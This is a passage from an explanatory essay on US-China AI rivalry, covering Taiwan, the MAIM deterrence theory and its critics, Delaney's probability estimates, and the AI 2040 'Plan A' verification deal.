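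If this is right, the country most likely to be behind does not yet believe that being behind would be fatal. That makes an early Chinese attack improbable, but it doesn't make the situation stable. The leader is the one that believes the race can be won decisively, and in *AI 2027* the leader is also the first to plan strikes on data centers. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. These are a think tank's suggestions, and the exercise might well end in advice to do nothing, but they show that Americans are also considering what to do if they fall behind. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly, and a government that recognized the issue late would have little time to consider anything except drastic measures.

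Neither side can tell from the size of the gap alone whether it will be decisive. Pimpale's figure of seven months is close to the six-month gap in the scenario for mid-2026. A competitor can survive being seven months behind at an ordinary pace of progress, but in an intelligence explosion, seven months could separate AI that merely helps with research from superintelligence. States would have to foresee the explosion to foresee a decisive lead, and experts disagree about whether to expect one.

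States would also have to believe that the leader could keep its lead. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies are years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled state hackers. Until they can do so, China can reasonably hope to become competitive again by stealing those models.

Given this doubt, a government could choose measures that make sense whichever way the race goes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI instead of on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A country confident that it could withstand a setback would have less reason to attack out of fear of one.

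### A war over Taiwan

The most likely cause of a war between the United States and China may be a dispute over Taiwan that has nothing to do with superintelligence. China claims the island and would probably fight if it formally declared independence. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a short post about how such a war might merge with those over Ukraine and Iran, notes that Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be able to win a war for Taiwan by 2027. It adds that this does not mean China plans to attack that year.

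Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Such a war could start before either government had decided what it thought about superintelligence. The data centers would be targets because the countries were already at war, whereas in Alexander's argument the approach of superintelligence provokes the war.

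China might also choose war because of AI. A reader's comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that cutting off America's supply of Taiwanese chips could leave the two countries with about the same amount of compute. Neither would then have a lead it could use to make its AI safer, as OpenBrain uses its lead in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Equality is far from certain, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips for much of its computing power, and the United States would keep its existing chips and the output of a Taiwanese-owned factory in Arizona. The balance would depend largely on whether American or Chinese factories could expand faster during a war.

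The loss of Taiwan's factories would also take time to matter, because it would slow the construction of new data centers but leave existing ones running. A laggard three months from defeat would gain almost nothing from it and would have to consider attacking the data centers themselves. The benefit could be considerable if the laggard expected the leader to need several more years. If China ever attacked Taiwan mainly to hold back American AI, it would therefore have reason to do so early, while the gap still looked modest.

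## Sabotage as a deterrent, and agreement as the alternative

Bombing data centers is the most drastic way a laggard could disrupt the leader's AI project, but it could also sabotage the project more quietly. If the leader expected this, it might see no point in racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month before *AI 2027*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could always destroy it in return.

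### How MAIM is supposed to work

A state that builds a superintelligence may be able to dominate all others if it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including that state's allies. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they trust the government behind it. Alexander's argument relies only on the fear of domination. The fear of lost control makes rivals harder to dissuade, because a promise to treat China generously would do little to reassure it if the leader can't control its own AI.

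The possible responses form an escalation ladder. Espionage is the lowest step, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, kinetic strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that climbs one step at a time gives its rival a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that some critics have confused. The descriptive claim is that MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and no great power would let a rival finish one that threatened its survival. The normative claim is that states should maintain MAIM and make it more stable. They would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, build data centers far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them.

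The evidence for the descriptive claim is mixed. The means of sabotage exist. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that state-affiliated hackers remain inside American critical infrastructure. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet seems to be using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Successful sabotage might stay secret, but secrecy wouldn't explain the apparent absence of threats, since a threat can only deter people who know about it.

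Alexander sees a laggard's incentive to attack as a reason for war, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of attack could stop the race before war begins. In Alexander's example, the leader keeps going and the laggard has to decide how to respond. Under MAIM, the leader foresees that decision and holds back. Because the leader's data centers remain exposed, the laggard doesn't need an enforceable promise of restraint. If it knows it can still cripple them next year, it has less reason to attack today.

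This puts MAIM at odds with Burdette and Demelash, who want data centers dispersed and hardened so that attacks would achieve less. Both sides may be right at different times, because hardening makes a project a poor target once it is complete, but gives the side that is behind a reason to attack soon while it is still under way.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and gives each a probability:

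1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. The other 75% covers several very different outcomes.

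| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes such a delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes such a delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

By Delaney's definition of the second step, a six-month delay happens in both of the last two rows, which total 42%. In the 25% case, the United States also gives up the race. The 17% case is closest to what Alexander fears, because China has done serious damage and the Americans are still racing. They might retaliate, or they might just move their work to better-protected sites. The 28% case isn't entirely safe either, since it includes failed Chinese attacks.

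These are one analyst's rough guesses, and multiplying them treats the steps as more independent than they are. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. If China attacked mainly when it expected Washington to give way, the second probability should be lower and the third higher.

Delaney expects the United States to back down mainly because Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could make backing down easier by offering to limit its own AI too. But American hawks might see any concession as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think China was bluffing.

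People could also disagree about whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks humanity needs a long pause to learn how to control superintelligence might accept some risk of escalation to get one, but someone more worried about nuclear war, or about sharing the future with the Chinese government, might not. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, so that rivals can see what they are doing, while its opponents should harden data centers and threaten severe retaliation.

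### Would the threat deter anyone?

Within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives states no reason to stop racing. A state that halts its AI program loses it anyway, while a state that races may lose its program to sabotage but at least has a chance of winning.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that the threat of sabotage could be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would push that state toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The phrase is vague, but such steps seem to lead back toward the war that deterrence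 is meant to prevent.

Their better answer, which they don't develop, is to tie the threat to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A state could give up recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry, which it would lose if an attack destroyed its data centers. Stopping would then do it less harm than being attacked, as deterrence requires.

This answer works only if both sides can recognize a recursion. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Of those that MAIM lacks, he thinks the most important is a clear red line that rivals can monitor. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that purpose. If rivals wait until AI does all the research, they may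 have very little time left to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that red lines don't need to be precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

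The comparison is only partly convincing, because both governments would notice a national blackout on the same day, whereas research would be automated gradually. According to the *AI 2027* team, AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and in their story the speedup in the United States reaches a factor of 25. China would have to decide at what point between the two the danger had become intolerable, and the United States would have to guess what China had decided.

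China would also find it hard to know what the figure was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see one. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

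Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility does make conflict more likely, but that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right, but the point supports their diagnosis better than their remedy, which depends on good visibility more than most remedies do. They are more persuasive when they point out that security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced spies to learn a great deal. But lax security also lets China steal the models, so American companies have good reason to tighten it.

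The RAND researchers worried most about escalation. Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they doubted either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and easily misreading them.

Milder attacks are less dangerous, but they may not achieve enough. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't halt either. A state that needed to stop its rival, rather than slow it, would therefore feel pressure to escalate.

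Hendrycks and Khoja say that such critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race would create. They go further than Alexander, writing that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and don't cooperate. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM's announced ladder would make the race less volatile by showing each side what to expect.

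*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, raises the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who carried out an attack. But they also say that the leader would learn from early attacks that it had crossed a line, and it can't reliably learn this from an anonymous attack. A company whose training run fails may suspect a software bug, or the wrong country.

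Their reply is strongest as an argument about how cooperation might begin. Governments probably wouldn't accept a voluntary halt without a system for detecting and stopping cheating, and fear of sabotage might persuade them to build one. If they did, MAIM would start to resemble the deal Alexander hoped for.

### A deal that assumes cheating

Human diplomats never reach that deal in *AI 2027*, but they do in *AI 2040*, a second scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", the course that Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend, though they don't predict that governments will follow it. Alexander wrote a little of the text but is not a co-author this time. He explains the plan on his blog in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

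The scenario assumes that American leaders make wise decisions, but it doesn't assume the same of Chinese leaders, who follow their own interests and cheat if it benefits them. They agree to the deal because they share some American worries about the speed of AI progress, and because they are losing, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

To make cheating detectable, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow the chips to licensed buyers. The governments then track down existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments can trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, all these chips go to licensed data centers, where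 each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

China might still hide the remaining 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion with so few chips. Meanwhile, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

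The plan also needs a punishment for cheating, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, under the same arrangement in reverse. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. This version is better equipped because the treaty defines the red line and auditors check whether either country has crossed it.

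The main objection is that if the deal collapsed, Alexander's period of instability would return, with days to act instead of months. Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world keep building chips. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

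Forethought also doubts that a country would carry out the punishment. Suppose China caught the United States cheating. China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could join the race. Destroying the data centers would devastate both economies. It would also hurt China's chances in any later race, because each country would keep a reserve of chips, and the American reserve would be ten times larger. If each government expected the other to hesitate, both would be tempted to cheat.

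This is a serious weakness in a plan meant to last into the 2040s, though how much it matters depends on the alternative. Forethought concedes that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster would do little further harm. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but would rather limit the number of chips at first and let software improve slowly. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, but it would be much easier for governments to allow more chips later than to persuade them to destroy chips they already had.

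The deal also has to be acceptable to both the American and Chinese governments. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A July 2026 paper from NIPP, an American defense think tank, opposes any AI arms control with China, arguing that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. Alexander takes a similar view of China's position, but he sees it as the reason China might agree.

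Even a signed deal may collapse. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls this the biggest risk of moving too slowly. The START and New START nuclear weapons treaties held for decades, but broke down in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its main work within a decade or two.

### Restraint and resilience

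Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and make its data centers and the rest of society more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, the country that is behind has much less reason to attack. In a rapid intelligence explosion, however, its promise not to attack would be no more reliable than the leader's promise to be generous.

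The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller requires even less of China, because the United States could adopt it without waiting for an agreement. But resilience mainly protects Americans from a Chinese attack. It does little to reduce the fear that might cause one, because China could no longer stop an American AI industry that could survive any sabotage.

### Talks between the United States and China

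The two governments have a dialogue on AI but little trust in each other. After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, CSIS considered it an open question whether the United States could pursue stability with China in cyberspace, where sabotage of AI projects would probably begin. In December 2025, the American government had paused plans to sanction China over the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials worried that sanctions would hurt a broader trade deal.

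Talking could help if, for example, an American company mistook a failed training run for Chinese sabotage, but it would not help a country that correctly understood how far behind it was. In that case, the two countries would need limits that each could check. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Even if serious work began now, it might not be finished before the superhuman AI researcher that the *AI 2027* team expects in 2027.
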